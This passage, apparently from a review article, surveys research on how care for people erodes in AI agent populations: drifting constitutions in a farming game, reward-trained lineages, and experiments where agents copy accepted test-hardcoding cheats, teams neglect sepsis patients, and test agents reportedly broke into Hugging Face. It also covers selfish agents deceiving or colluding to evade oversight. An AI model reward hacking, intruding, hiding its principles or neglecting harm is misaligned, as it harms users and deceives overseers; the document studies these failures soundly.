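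This example again has ten farms, with thresholds of 50% and 85%, and pragmatic enforcers share half their output above the second threshold. A lone pragmatic enforcer takes over a selfish population about 14% of the time, compared with 0.005% for a lone norm enforcer. A lone selfish farm takes over a pragmatic population about 0.2% of the time. Pragmatic enforcers therefore make up about 98% of the population on average over the long run.

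That figure assumes that selfish constitutions turn pragmatic as often as pragmatic ones turn selfish. Chassang regards equal rates as optimistic, because there are many ways to weaken or forget a principle and few ways to rediscover it. If losing the principle were 100 times as likely as regaining it, pragmatic enforcers in the same ten-farm example would have a long-run share of about 39%.

A similar rule may have helped punishment to evolve among people. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010), in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, modelled groups in which those willing to punish first signal that they are. If too few others signal, they neither cooperate nor punish, and lose only what the signal took. Punishers also lose less when there are more of them. In the main example, the combined loss of ten punishers is a tenth of what one would lose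 alone. Such punishers can spread from very low numbers if group members are about as closely related as hunter-gatherers are. But they benefit from the cooperation they bring about, whereas pragmatic AI agents get nothing back for what they send to people.

### A simulation with language-model farmers

Chassang also ran the game with a language model, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, making every decision. Each run had 100 farms and lasted 100 rounds. All the farms in a run started with the same constitution, and each of the four constitutions had ten runs with matching random seeds.

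Under the altruist constitution's two principles, the agent must return at least 50% of its beer to people and avoid rotten seeds. The enforcer constitution adds a third principle, that the agent must reject partners that don't commit to returning at least 40%. Under the norm enforcer's fourth principle, the agent must also reject partners that don't restrict their own trade, or that don't require their partners to do the same and to have a rule like this one.

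In the planting stage, agents can learn which seeds yield the most. Seeds come in five colours that yield between one and five units each, with a ranking that differs between farms, and rotten seeds yield nothing. Each round, an agent chooses between two random seeds. Its constitution is its only memory, so notes about good seeds and principles about people have to share the same limited space.

Constitutions mutate in two ways. After each round, the model has a 25% chance of rewriting one randomly chosen principle in each farm's constitution from scratch, using only the record of that farm's last round. Then every farm revises its whole constitution. The model is instructed to keep existing principles unless it can merge them without losing information, and to add new observations. A constitution can hold up to ten principles of at most 50 words each. Forty farms close each round, and each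 new farm inherits its parent's constitution.

The table gives averages over the ten runs, with standard errors in brackets. The first column of figures shows the percentage of all beer that went to people, which Chassang calls the alignment share.

| Starting constitution | Alignment share | Beer sent to people | Beer produced | Successful trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 13.9% (0.65) | 2,371 (114) | 17,016 (34) | 99.1% (0.08) |
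| Enforcer | 21.6% (1.20) | 3,412 (177) | 15,787 (72) | 91.8% (0.36) |
| Norm enforcer | 26.7% (1.90) | 3,472 (246) | 13,034 (173) | 76.3% (0.95) |
| Pragmatic norm enforcer | 33.0% (1.58) | 4,334 (194) | 13,162 (182) | 76.5% (1.01) |

Alignment fell over time under every constitution. In the last 20 rounds, farms that had started as altruists, enforcers or norm enforcers sent people only about 6% of their beer. The pragmatic farms sent a larger share than the others throughout, but their share also declined. If altruist farms had kept to their first principle, people would have received at least 8,500 units of beer. Even under the best constitution, they received only about half that.

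Enforcing the norm among enforcers did little for people. The norm enforcers sent a larger share of their beer than the simple enforcers did (p = 0.059), but they refused so many trades that they had less beer to share, so people received almost the same amount (p = 0.86). Pragmatic enforcers refused about as many trades as norm enforcers but delivered 25% more beer. Chassang attributes this to their being selective only when it didn't undermine their own growth.

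Most constitutions that turned selfish did so gradually. Commitments to people became weaker or conditional, or were replaced by advice about seeds and growth, and many late constitutions still contained some rule about sharing. Chassang sees a similar drift among the agents in the Hugging Face intrusion of 2026. Farms still turned down many partners at the end of the runs, so a population can keep refusing trades after it has mostly stopped the sharing that those refusals were meant to enforce.

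Frequent mutation, rather than stochastic instability, is probably the main cause of the decline. If mutations were rare, selfish farms would almost never take over a population of 100 norm enforcers, and certainly not within 100 rounds. But in the simulation, even without the full revisions, random rewriting erased any given principle at about 2.5% of farms per round. At that rate, a third of all farms would have lost their sharing principle within 16 rounds if selection had not removed the affected farms. Chassang chose high rates of mutation and closure to save money by speeding up evolution, so the simulation is a poor guide to how fast care would decline in practice.

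Smaller models gave similar results. In ten runs per constitution with the open-weight model Qwen3-8B, the alignment shares were 16.9%, 25.2%, 27.1% and 34.4%, in the same order as in the table. Chassang also tried two methods of choosing which principle to rewrite, running each constitution once per method with gpt-5-mini. Pragmatic farms did best both times, with 42.1% and 39.9%, but under the second method the norm enforcers sent people a smaller share than the simple enforcers.

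Repetition may explain part of the pragmatic constitution's lead. Three of its five principles mention returning beer to people, compared with one in the altruist constitution, so random rewriting is less likely to erase every mention. Its agents also receive the average share that went to people each round, which may remind them to return beer. Testing a longer altruist constitution that repeated its instruction three times would help to separate these effects from the pragmatic rule itself.

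### What people lose when care is suspended

Pragmatic enforcers survive by reducing or suspending their care when too few others share it. In the theoretical version, with a second threshold of 85%, people would receive nothing even if 80 of 100 farms carried the pragmatic constitution. The people in this economy have no other income, because AI agents do all the work.

The constitution in the simulation is milder. It tells agents to return 50% of their beer if their partner commits to sharing and 30% otherwise, so it never tells them to return nothing. When the average share sent to people falls below 40%, it also relaxes the agents' trading rules to require only that a partner return something. The average over the whole run was 33%, so the relaxed rule must have applied for part of it.

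Chassang argues that a constitution that relaxes principles that require sacrifice during hard times may preserve them better than one whose followers die out. This is reasonable if the hard times are short, but less reassuring if a selfish majority lasts for many rounds, because people may not be able to wait that long for agents to start caring again.

Copying errors can weaken suspended care, just as drift weakens unused punishment. While pragmatic enforcers are below the first threshold, they behave like selfish farms and grow at the same rate. A copy that loses the instruction to resume sharing therefore has no disadvantage, and selection does not remove it. Its behaviour would not reveal the loss until pragmatic farms were common again and it failed to share.

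It is also unclear whether such an agent has a caring disposition at all. It makes sacrifices for people while there are enough agents like it, but stops when doing so would threaten its lineage. A pragmatic agent that always sent people some minimum amount would have a better claim to being caring, but it would compete less well when rare.

### Can agents see each other's principles?

The farming game assumes that agents can read their partner's real constitution before they trade. But farms share their beer after trading, so a constitutional promise to share 50% helps people only if the agent later keeps it. Chassang points out that Anthropic publishes a detailed constitution for its model Claude, but outsiders would find it hard to check whether Claude applies it in every important decision. A full check might reveal a company's trade secrets.

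A small change to the model shows how much deception it can tolerate. Suppose a selfish farm passes as a norm enforcer with probability m. While selfish farms are rare, each invests m on average, and each norm enforcer invests 1 − s. Exclusion therefore stops them from spreading only if

m < 1 − s

When half of output is shared, exclusion works only if selfish farms fool their partners less than half the time. If they succeed a quarter of the time, the largest invasion that norm enforcers can withstand falls from 33% of the population to 22%. If norm enforcers mistakenly reject each other in a fifth of their meetings, the rate at which selfish farms fool their partners must stay below 40% for exclusion to work.

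Agents must also understand their partners' constitutions. Qwen3-8B and gpt-5-mini had more trouble with this than gpt-6-luna did, so Chassang gave those two models summaries.

Agents could judge partners by their past choices instead of their written principles, as Chassang suggests. That would make false promises less useful. But a farm that sent people 49% of its beer instead of 50% might go unnoticed, like the slightly selfish machines in Ely and Szentes's economy.

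Chassang also proposes training agents to recognise bad behaviour in others, keep the evidence and report it to people or other agents. No central monitor could observe every interaction in a large population, but the agents' trading partners could observe many of them. Developers could also keep some of their best models out of general use, as doctors do with certain antibiotics, so that the agents those models may have to police cannot adapt to them first.

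### When the selfish don't need anyone else

Refusing to trade with an agent hurts it only if it needs to trade. A selfish farm that could grow both barley and hops would invest all its beer no matter how many partners refused it, and it would grow twice as fast as norm enforcers that shared half of theirs. Chassang accepts that agents can discipline each other only while production remains largely decentralised, and that the method fails if a few large, integrated producers take over.

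Selfish agents could also get around a boycott by finding each other. The game pairs farms at random, so a rare selfish farm almost never meets another. Suppose instead that a farm can arrange to meet its own type with probability a, and otherwise meets a random farm. A rare selfish farm then invests about a, so it can spread if a is greater than 1 − s. With half of output shared, selfish farms need to find each other just over half the time. Copies from one lineage may manage this easily, since they could recognise each other and run on the same company's computers. By cooperating with each other, selfish copies would then protect their lineage from a boycott by the agents that care about people.

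Norm enforcers can withstand a selfish minority of up to a third, but they have no defence if most of them drift in the same direction. That could happen if a few companies supplied the language models behind most agents. In every run of the simulation, one model revised all 100 constitutions, so any tendency it had to weaken principles about people affected the whole population at once. Chassang doesn't think relying on a few suppliers would matter much, because each agent could still follow its own principles, but that may be too optimistic.

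### Punishment that helps the group

Costly punishment has survived in models of human evolution, but under easier conditions than those in the farming game. Chassang contrasts the game with a 2003 model by Robert Boyd and colleagues, in which punishing leaves the punisher worse off but makes the group cooperate better. Groups with more punishers do better than other groups, so punishment can spread through competition between groups. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles explain that even a modest group advantage can be enough in models of this kind because, when punishers are common, few people defect and punishers seldom have to punish anyone.

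Agents in the farming game who refuse to trade with the selfish enforce a norm that slows their own group's growth. If they all share half their beer, the group invests half of what it produces, while a separate group of selfish farms invests everything. The two groups might never trade with each other, but if they competed for the same land, the selfish group would expand twice as fast. Competition between groups therefore puts the caring group at a disadvantage here, whereas it helps the punishers in Boyd's model.

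Within a single group, though, punishment can protect a norm that does the group no good. In Henrich and Boyd's model, cooperators and defectors share the benefits of cooperation equally, so those benefits don't affect which of them does better. A member does better by cooperating if the expected loss from being punished for defecting is greater than the loss from cooperating, even if the group gains nothing. The same reasoning applies to a norm of giving beer to people. Agents could maintain such a norm for a long time if no outside group competed with them, or if people gave the caring group something in return that helped it grow.

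## A lineage of copies that learns from human rewards

The people in the farming game give agents nothing in return for care. They could instead reward good conduct by letting well-behaved agents multiply. In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) model a lineage of AI copies whose growth depends on what people reward. They ask how the lineage should divide its copies between finishing jobs and following rules, and how long learned conduct lasts after people stop rewarding it.

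In each round, every copy meets the same situation and chooses between two actions. The task action completes the assigned job, and the conduct action follows a rule that conflicts with the job. For example, if somebody asks an assistant for a confidential document, sending it is the task action and withholding it is the conduct action. People then reward one of the two actions, the same one for every copy. Each copy that took the rewarded action leaves m successors, and the rest leave none. The copies inherit a policy that sets the fraction f of copies that take the task action in each situation.

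### Why an 80/20 split grows fastest

Suppose people reward the task action in 80% of rounds and the conduct action in 20%. A single copy has the best odds of surviving if it always takes the task action. But if every copy does so, the whole lineage dies in the first round in which people reward the conduct action, which on average is the fifth.

A lineage multiplies by mf in a task round and by m(1 − f) in a conduct round. Because growth compounds, its long-run size depends on the average logarithm of these factors:

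log m + 0.8 log f + 0.2 log(1 − f)

This is highest where 0.8/f = 0.2/(1 − f), which gives f = 0.8. So the lineage grows fastest when 80% of its copies take the task action, even though each copy then earns a reward only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. The same argument works for any reward frequency: a lineage grows fastest when its copies take each action as often as people reward it, a pattern called probability matching.

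The table shows what happens over ten rounds, eight of which reward the task, if each rewarded copy leaves two successors.

| Copies taking the task action | Chance that a copy earns a reward | Lineage's size after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1.0 times the original |
| 80% | 68% | 6.9 times |
| 95% | 77% | 1.7 times |
| 100% | 80% | extinct |

The copies that take the conduct action have poor odds, but they are the only ones left after a conduct round, so they keep the lineage from dying out.

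### What a 95/5 split costs

A lineage that splits its copies 95/5 does slightly better than the 80/20 lineage in task rounds, because more of its copies multiply. In a conduct round, however, it keeps only 5% of its copies instead of 20%. If p is the frequency with which people reward the task, the average loss in log growth per round is

p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f))

With p = 0.8 and f = 0.95, this is −0.137 + 0.277 = 0.14. The 95/5 lineage therefore shrinks by about 13% per round relative to the 80/20 lineage, and after ten typical rounds it is a quarter of that lineage's size.

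This formula is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, applied here to the lineage's split and people's reward frequencies. It also gives the growth a gambler loses by betting according to the wrong odds. Small errors cause little loss, only 0.009 per round for an 85/15 split, but the loss grows without limit as f approaches 100%.

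### Task-only, fixed-weight and learned policies

Designers rarely know how often people will reward each action. Brennan and colleagues compare three ways of setting a policy without this knowledge.

In the sandboxes discussed here, an automated scorer checks only whether the agent finished its task. A task-only policy, which always takes the task action, grows at least as fast as any other policy in such a sandbox, but among people it dies out in the first conduct round. Success in such a sandbox is therefore no evidence of good conduct elsewhere.

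A fixed-weight policy compares what is at stake on each side. Let T be the task stakes, such as the urgency of a request, and C the conduct stakes, such as the sensitivity of a document. With fixed weights a and b, the share of copies that takes the task action is

f = 1/(1 + e^(bC − aT))

If a is above zero, a sufficiently urgent request overrides any rule, even one that people never want broken. If a is zero, urgency has no effect on the policy, but then at most half the copies take the task action even where people nearly always reward it.

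A learned policy counts rewards. After n rounds in a given situation, of which k rewarded the task, the share of copies that takes the task action is

f = (1 + k)/(2 + n)

The extra numbers represent one imaginary round of each kind, so the lineage starts with an even split. As the lineage gains experience, f approaches the frequency with which people actually give rewards. Brennan and colleagues call this process socialization when the rewards come from people. Since the stakes do not enter the formula, making a task more valuable cannot induce a violation.

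They tested the policies on 144 equally common situations with different stakes. In 60 of these, people never rewarded the task. The task-only lineage lasted 1.6 rounds on average. The best possible fixed weights lost 0.074 in log growth per round, however long the lineage ran. The learned policy overtook them after about 1,260 rounds, and after 20,000 rounds its loss had fallen to 0.005. In one simulated run, though, it still broke the rule more often than the fixed-weight policy in 20 of the 60 situations where people never rewarded doing so.

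This can happen even if no individual lineage learns. Suppose a population begins with many lineages whose splits never change and are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Selection then shifts the population's average split according to exactly the same counting rule.

### How later training undoes learned conduct

Suppose a lineage has met a situation 100 times among people, who rewarded conduct every time. About 1% of its copies now break the rule. A developer then trains it in a sandbox that rewards only the task. After n sandbox rounds in that situation, the share of copies that breaks the rule is

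(1 + n)/(102 + n)

This reaches one half at n = 100. Reversing the lineage's usual behaviour takes about as many sandbox rounds as there were earlier conduct rounds, so more conduct rounds give proportionally more protection.

Violations appear much sooner than reversal. An evaluator who checks one random copy per round will probably see a violation within 12 sandbox rounds. The chance of seeing one in round n is roughly n/100, and these chances add up to about n²/200 over n rounds. The waiting time therefore grows only with the square root of the number of conduct rounds. After 1,000 conduct rounds, reversal takes 1,000 sandbox rounds, but the evaluator will probably see a violation within 37. An evaluator who checks 100 copies per round will probably see one within four rounds.

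This protection depends on memory. If a learner moves its split a tenth of the way towards the latest reward after each round, a sandbox reverses its behaviour within seven rounds, no matter how long people have trained it. But a short memory also lets a learner follow people's judgments when they change and lose bad habits quickly. A learner that remembers everything keeps its bad habits too. If it has spent 100 rounds in a sandbox, people need about 100 conduct rounds to bring violations down to half.

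Brennan and colleagues conclude that developers must either reward conduct in later training as well or keep the sandbox from changing the policy. Developers could do the latter by restoring the agents from a saved original after each sandbox session.

### When a fixed prohibition does better

A learned policy's formula always leaves a small share of violations, whereas a prohibition removes the task action altogether. Later training cannot undo the prohibition, so it stays in place even when evidence shows that it should change. For example, a ban on sharing medical records would stop an assistant from sending them to a doctor in an emergency.

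Designers can also choose an option in between. They can give the learner a strong prior, such as 10,000 imaginary rounds in which people rewarded conduct. Or they can start it with a 99% probability that people never reward the task here, which falls to zero the first time people do. The table covers 139 rounds in one situation with 100 copies. The middle column applies if people never reward the task, and the last column applies if they reward it in 5% of rounds. The last column also assumes that the operator restores the fleet to 100 copies after each round with survivors.

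| Policy | Chance of no violation if the rule is right | Chance of survival if the rule is sometimes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner | below 0.01% | 92% |
| Strong prior | 25% | 0.1% |
| 99% certainty | 37% | 4% |
| Prohibition | 100% | 0.1% |

A prohibition is clearly best when designers are sure of the rule and a single violation would end the deployment, for instance because a regulator would shut it down. If they are wrong about the rule, the policies that best prevent violations are also the most likely to end the lineage. The two intermediate options also differ in how many sandbox rounds it takes to reverse the learner's behaviour. After 100 conduct rounds, a learner with the strong prior needs about 10,100. The learner with 99% certainty loses that certainty in the first sandbox round and then needs only about 100.

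### Experiments with small neural networks

Real AI systems don't keep a tally for each situation, so Brennan and colleagues tested whether neural networks would behave similarly. Each network had two hidden layers of 32 units, took the task and conduct stakes as input, and output a probability of taking the task action. Training covered the same 144 situations, with 20,000 rounds of human rewards (about 139 per situation) followed by 3,000 sandbox rounds (about 21 per situation). The human rewards were simulated, drawn from the same frequencies as before.

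Some networks learned to predict which action people would reward. Others used REINFORCE, a method that makes rewarded actions more likely. Networks with full replay kept training on examples from their whole history, while those without replay trained only on the newest example. The results below are averages over five runs. The last column gives the rate of violations in situations where people never rewarded the task.

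| Learner | Loss in log growth after human rewards | Violations after the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Counting rule | 0.0048 | 13% |
| Prediction, full replay | 0.0011 | 12% |
| Prediction, no replay | 0.13 | over 99% |
| REINFORCE, full replay | 1.1 | at most 0.01% |
| REINFORCE, no replay | 1.3 | 100% |

The prediction network with full replay behaved much like the counting rule, and more experience protected it about as the theory predicts. After 14, 139 and 1,389 rounds of human rewards per situation, it took 15, 129 and 1,197 sandbox rounds, respectively, to reverse the network's behaviour. Without replay, a single sandbox round per situation was enough at all three levels of experience.

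REINFORCE networks maximise each copy's own chance of a reward, so they nearly always took whichever action people rewarded more often. This policy exposes a lineage to extinction. With full replay, such a network resisted the sandbox best, probably because conduct was still the action rewarded more often in its history.

Replay also preserved bad habits. When 2,000 sandbox rounds came first, the prediction network with full replay still broke rules about 10% of the time after 20,000 rounds of human rewards. Without replay, the network's rate of rule-breaking fell below 10% within about 30 rounds.

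The networks behaved less reliably outside the range they had trained on. Brennan and colleagues raised the task stakes to twice the training maximum in situations where people never rewarded the task. The prediction networks then broke the rule 8 or 9% of the time, and the REINFORCE networks 69% or 83%. A prediction network with an extra input that marked these situations as off-limits still broke the rule 43% of the time. Its five runs ranged from 13% to 96%, so this estimate is imprecise.

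Brennan and colleagues don't claim that deployed language models work this way. Their networks are tiny, and their training leaves out most of what developers do to align a language model. They cite the Hugging Face intrusion as motivation, but say that such incidents don't show that selection produced the agents' behaviour. Their theoretical agents cannot manipulate an evaluator, ask for clarification or defer to a person. They propose an experiment on an open-weight language model, in which they would vary the task stakes, the order of the two kinds of training and the amount of replay.

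### Does care survive in this model?

Suppose the conduct action is now protecting a person at the expense of the task. The fastest-growing lineage protects people as often as people reward protection. If people reward protection in 99% of rounds and mistakenly reward neglect in the other 1%, then in each round about 100 copies in a fleet of 10,000 will neglect people. Inconsistent rewards therefore preserve a mixture of behaviour indefinitely. A lineage that always protected people would die out the first time people mistakenly rewarded neglect, on average after 100 rounds.

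Selection also removes care that goes beyond what people reward. Suppose people reward protection in only 20% of rounds, but a lineage cares enough that half its copies provide it. Its log growth per round is 0.19 lower than that of a lineage in which 20% of copies provide protection, so it falls to half that lineage's size in about four typical rounds.

The behavior that survives need not come from a caring disposition, because it doesn't reduce the growth of the lineage as a whole. An individual copy accepts worse odds when it takes the less rewarded action, but its sacrifice protects its own lineage, so this is cooperation among copies. Brennan and colleagues make the related point that the rewards may reflect some people's judgments more than others' and may not match what people ought to value.

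### If unrewarded copies also multiply

The 80/20 result assumes that a copy leaves no successors if it takes the unrewarded action. In practice, a customer might give a disappointing assistant less work without dropping it. When Brennan and colleagues relax this assumption, the best split changes a great deal.

Suppose people still reward the task in 80% of rounds, but copies that break a rule in a conduct round leave 10% as many successors as rewarded copies. The lineage now grows fastest with 89% of its copies on the task. If the copies that break a rule leave 20% as many successors, the lineage grows fastest with all its copies on the task, and good conduct disappears.

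Leniency towards copies that refuse a task has the opposite effect. By the same formula, if violators leave no successors but copies that wrongly refuse a task lose at most a fifth of theirs, the lineage does best when every copy follows the rule, even though people reward the task four times as often. An operator who wants to preserve care should therefore punish neglect much more severely than excessive caution, so that a few mistaken rewards for neglect no longer eliminate a lineage that always protects people.

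The result also depends on all copies facing the same reward. A platform that applies one policy to every copy creates that condition, but separate customers may judge separate copies differently. If their judgments are fully independent, some copies always earn rewards, so the lineage grows fastest when every copy takes the action that people reward more often. With 80% of rewards going to the task, the best share of copies to put on the task is 88% if the copies share a reward in half of all rounds, and 97% if they share one in a tenth of rounds.

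Inconsistent rewards therefore preserve a mixture of caring and uncaring copies only if the inconsistency affects many copies at once. If independent reviewers each rewarded care 80% of the time, selection would favour a lineage in which every copy cared for people, whereas at 20% it would favour one in which none did.

### Inheriting the wrong lesson

Socialization lets copies inherit what earlier copies learned, which most animals cannot do through their genes. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares the speed of three kinds of evolution. With fixed inheritance, a population can improve only as its better types spread, which may take arbitrarily long if those types are rare. Inherited learning removes this delay if the learning works well enough. Adaptation is faster still when agents produce several variants of themselves, test them and keep the best.

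Lo and Zhao prove that agents with a faulty evaluator approach the wrong behaviour, and that testing more variants makes them approach it faster. For example, if the evaluator rewards the task 95% of the time but people reward it 80% of the time, the lineage will settle on the 95/5 split, with its loss of 0.14 per round. The agents' measured performance improves throughout. Selection on real outcomes can eventually correct the error, but perhaps only slowly.

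### After people lose control of copying

In Lo and Zhao's model of people restoring AI lineages after failures, if people stop controlling which copies multiply and no longer favour helpful ones in any way, the ratio of always-helpful to selfish copies shrinks as in the earlier example of a 5% disadvantage. With 50 rounds of training and deployment per human generation, the ratio falls to about 8% of its original value in one generation.

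The decline is slower if people still restore helpful copies more often. In simulations of three such cases, at least 87% of actions were helpful on average during the first human generation. But selection was moving the helpful share towards 48%, 38% and 20% in the three cases, and it typically took 12 to 45 human generations to get close. Helpful behavior soon after people give up control is therefore a poor predictor of long-term behavior.

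Helpfulness lasts only while AI lineages need people's help. In the earlier example, failures occur in 2% of rounds and helping uses 10% of a copy's resources. Under those conditions, once a lineage can restore itself about a fifth as well as people can, selection favours giving no help, however accurately people judge the lineage. A growing AI population can have the same effect without any new technology, because people have to spread a limited capacity for repairs over more copies.

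People may also stop rewarding good conduct. Checking how an AI behaves takes effort, but everyone benefits if the checks make AI more helpful. Lo and Zhao show that if people who don't check get the full benefit, selection among humans eventually eliminates those who do, which removes the reason for AI lineages to help. That selection is slow because humans reproduce slowly, but companies could stop checking much sooner if their competitors gained just as much from the checks.

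## AI agents that copied cheating and agents that refused

The copies in Brennan and colleagues' model learn only from rewards, but AI agents that work together can also learn from one another. They read each other's code, notes and messages, so one can copy another's behaviour within minutes. A bad habit can spread this way even if no agent multiplies and nobody changes a model's weights.

Chassang thinks this is what happened in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Ideas passed from agent to agent, though the official accounts don't suggest that the agents made full copies of themselves. Visible successes helped the rule-breakers win others over. Chassang compares these ideas to memes in biologist Richard Dawkins's original sense, meaning pieces of culture that spread between people somewhat as genes spread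 from parent to child.

In the Price equation, imitation counts as imperfect transmission. If every agent keeps running and none is duplicated, all agents have the same fitness, so the covariance term is zero and the whole change comes from the transmission term. An operator could therefore control all duplication of agents and still see good conduct disappear through imitation.

A simple condition decides whether imitation takes off. Suppose that n agents see each cheat and that each of them copies it with probability q. While cheating is rare, it spreads if

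nq > 1

This has the same form as the condition for parasitic ants that move between colonies. If 100 agents read a shared file, a cheat posted there can spread even if only 2% of its readers copy it.

### One accepted cheat

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured how readily agents copy a cheat. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid ran 17 experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it worked. Vaid wrote down the design and predictions before each experiment.

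Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade code that treated the test inputs as special cases. They also said that an agent that couldn't complete the task should write "ABORT" and explain why. An honest agent could do that or submit correct code that failed the test. A cheating agent typically wrote code that recognised the faulty test's input and returned the wrong answer needed to pass.

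Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. When these agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared file that showed what each teammate had submitted in the previous round. An automatic label marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests and rejected if it did not. In the first round, when the file was empty, 33% of agents cheated.

Teamwork itself did not cause the cheating. One sentence in the team instructions told agents that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. When Vaid removed it from the team instructions, only 4 of 68 agents with an empty file cheated.

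After the first round, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. This comparison may exaggerate the effect, because teams with a cheat in their file may have had problems that were easier to cheat on. But Vaid also set the number of accepted cheats directly and still found a large effect:

| Model | No cheats in the file | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
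|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 sessions where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another group's finding that an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did.

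### Permission and method

An accepted cheat shows agents how to cheat and suggests that the system tolerates it. To separate these two effects, Vaid showed agents the same cheat with different labels. They copied it much more often when it was labelled "accepted" than when it was labelled "rejected" or had no label. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat, copying fell from 96% to 68%.

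Permission therefore matters, but most agents still copied a cheat that was no longer approved. The study's design probably explains much of this, since every correct solution failed the faulty test and a teammate's cheat may have been the only passing code an agent had seen.

Vaid also looked for signs of permission inside a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, by training a probe on its internal activity. The scale ran from 0, for agents working alone, to 1, for agents told explicitly that cheating was allowed. Agents that saw a cheat labeled as accepted averaged 0.49, and those that saw the same cheat without labels averaged 0.35. The margins of error overlap, so this result is weak evidence that the label made the difference.

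The habit of cheating carried over to new work. After finishing one problem, agents received a second with an empty shared file. Within the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Replacing agents between tasks may therefore remove most of the habit, as long as the new agents don't read the old shared file.

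### Warnings, and networks of 256 agents

Honest agents could slow the spread of cheating by posting a warning in the team chat that named the faulty test and the rule. In one experiment, agents saw unlabeled work from six teammates, one of whom had cheated. Without a warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. With one warning 12 did, and with two warnings 2 did. If six agents saw each act of cheating and copied it at these rates, one act would lead to about 4.6 more without a warning, 0.9 with one warning and 0.15 with two, so a single warning would be just enough to stop cheating from spreading.

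Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted a cheat. After the same warning, 82% of agents copied an accepted cheat, compared with 20% for an unlabelled one. Where an objection appears may also matter. When a note of an honest teammate's decision to abort appeared in the shared file instead of the chat, 78 of 84 agents still copied the accepted cheat, compared with 81 without the note.

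Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent worked on one problem over several rounds and saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. Vaid planted one agent that cheated in every round and 64 that submitted honest code. On the first of two problems, when the planted honest agents stayed silent, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over four rounds. When the honest agents posted warnings, that share reached only 12%. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

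The planted cheat cannot explain all of this cheating. In the first of those rounds, at most six of the 191 other agents in a network (3%) could see it, yet 11% cheated. Seeing honest teammates fail may have prompted some of them. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, while none did when the file was empty.

No agent cheated on the second problem in any of 3,055 sessions. So how far cheating spreads depends heavily on the task, and Vaid tested only programming problems with a single faulty test.

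### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

An AI team can also let people down without any member breaking a rule. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, made up of a project manager and eight coders. Each team's agents all ran on the same model, and the study covered five of Anthropic's Claude models.

One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In this exercise, treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and missing a case was fatal. The instructions asked the program to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between saving patients and staying within the budget. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and catching 27 of them, the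 fewest that would meet the 95% target, would cost an average of at least $1,445 per patient.

With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less for the other two models. In a second task, recommending news articles, avoiding misinformation conflicted with attracting views. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. An operator therefore can't easily predict how a team of copies will behave from how the model behaves alone.

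Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group does less because someone else might act. They had another Claude model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, noticed the missed sepsis cases, and tried to fix the problem. All three were less common in Mythos Preview's teams than when the model worked alone. Some agents that noticed the harm ignored it, said another agent should deal with it, or argued that it didn't need fixing.

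Across the five models, single agents' programs caught 24 percentage points more sepsis cases than the teams' did. Once Srinivasan and colleagues adjusted for testing, noticing and fixing, only 4 points of that difference remained. They did not assign these behaviours at random, so they can't be sure the behaviours caused the gap. In the news task, the same behaviours accounted for only 16% of the difference, and even that could be due to chance.

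They then tried several ways of organising the teams. A designated safety lead was a coder with responsibility for the safety of the whole system and permission to change any file. A safety document was a specification that the project manager wrote and shared before dividing up the work. The table shows the average improvement over an ordinary team, in percentage points:

| Arrangement | Sepsis cases caught | News safety score |
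|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Team with group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Team with safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Team with safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |

Srinivasan and colleagues tried having coders review each other, adding a separate reviewer for each coder, and having the manager review everything. None of these consistently closed the gap, even when reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. One likely reason is that each reviewer judged one coder's part, while missed patients showed up only when somebody ran the assembled program. Reviewers could also only ask for changes, whereas the safety lead could edit anybody's file.

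Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the whole system's safety did not reliably help with the sepsis task either. Naming one agent worked better, presumably because that agent could not expect another to do the job. Most of the safety lead's benefit was associated with more testing and with noticing and fixing more problems. The document hardly changed those behaviours but seems to have made coders more cautious in their own parts, which may be why the lead and the document worked best together. In the news task, however, the lead helped little on its own, and the combination recovered only about two thirds of the single agent's advantage.

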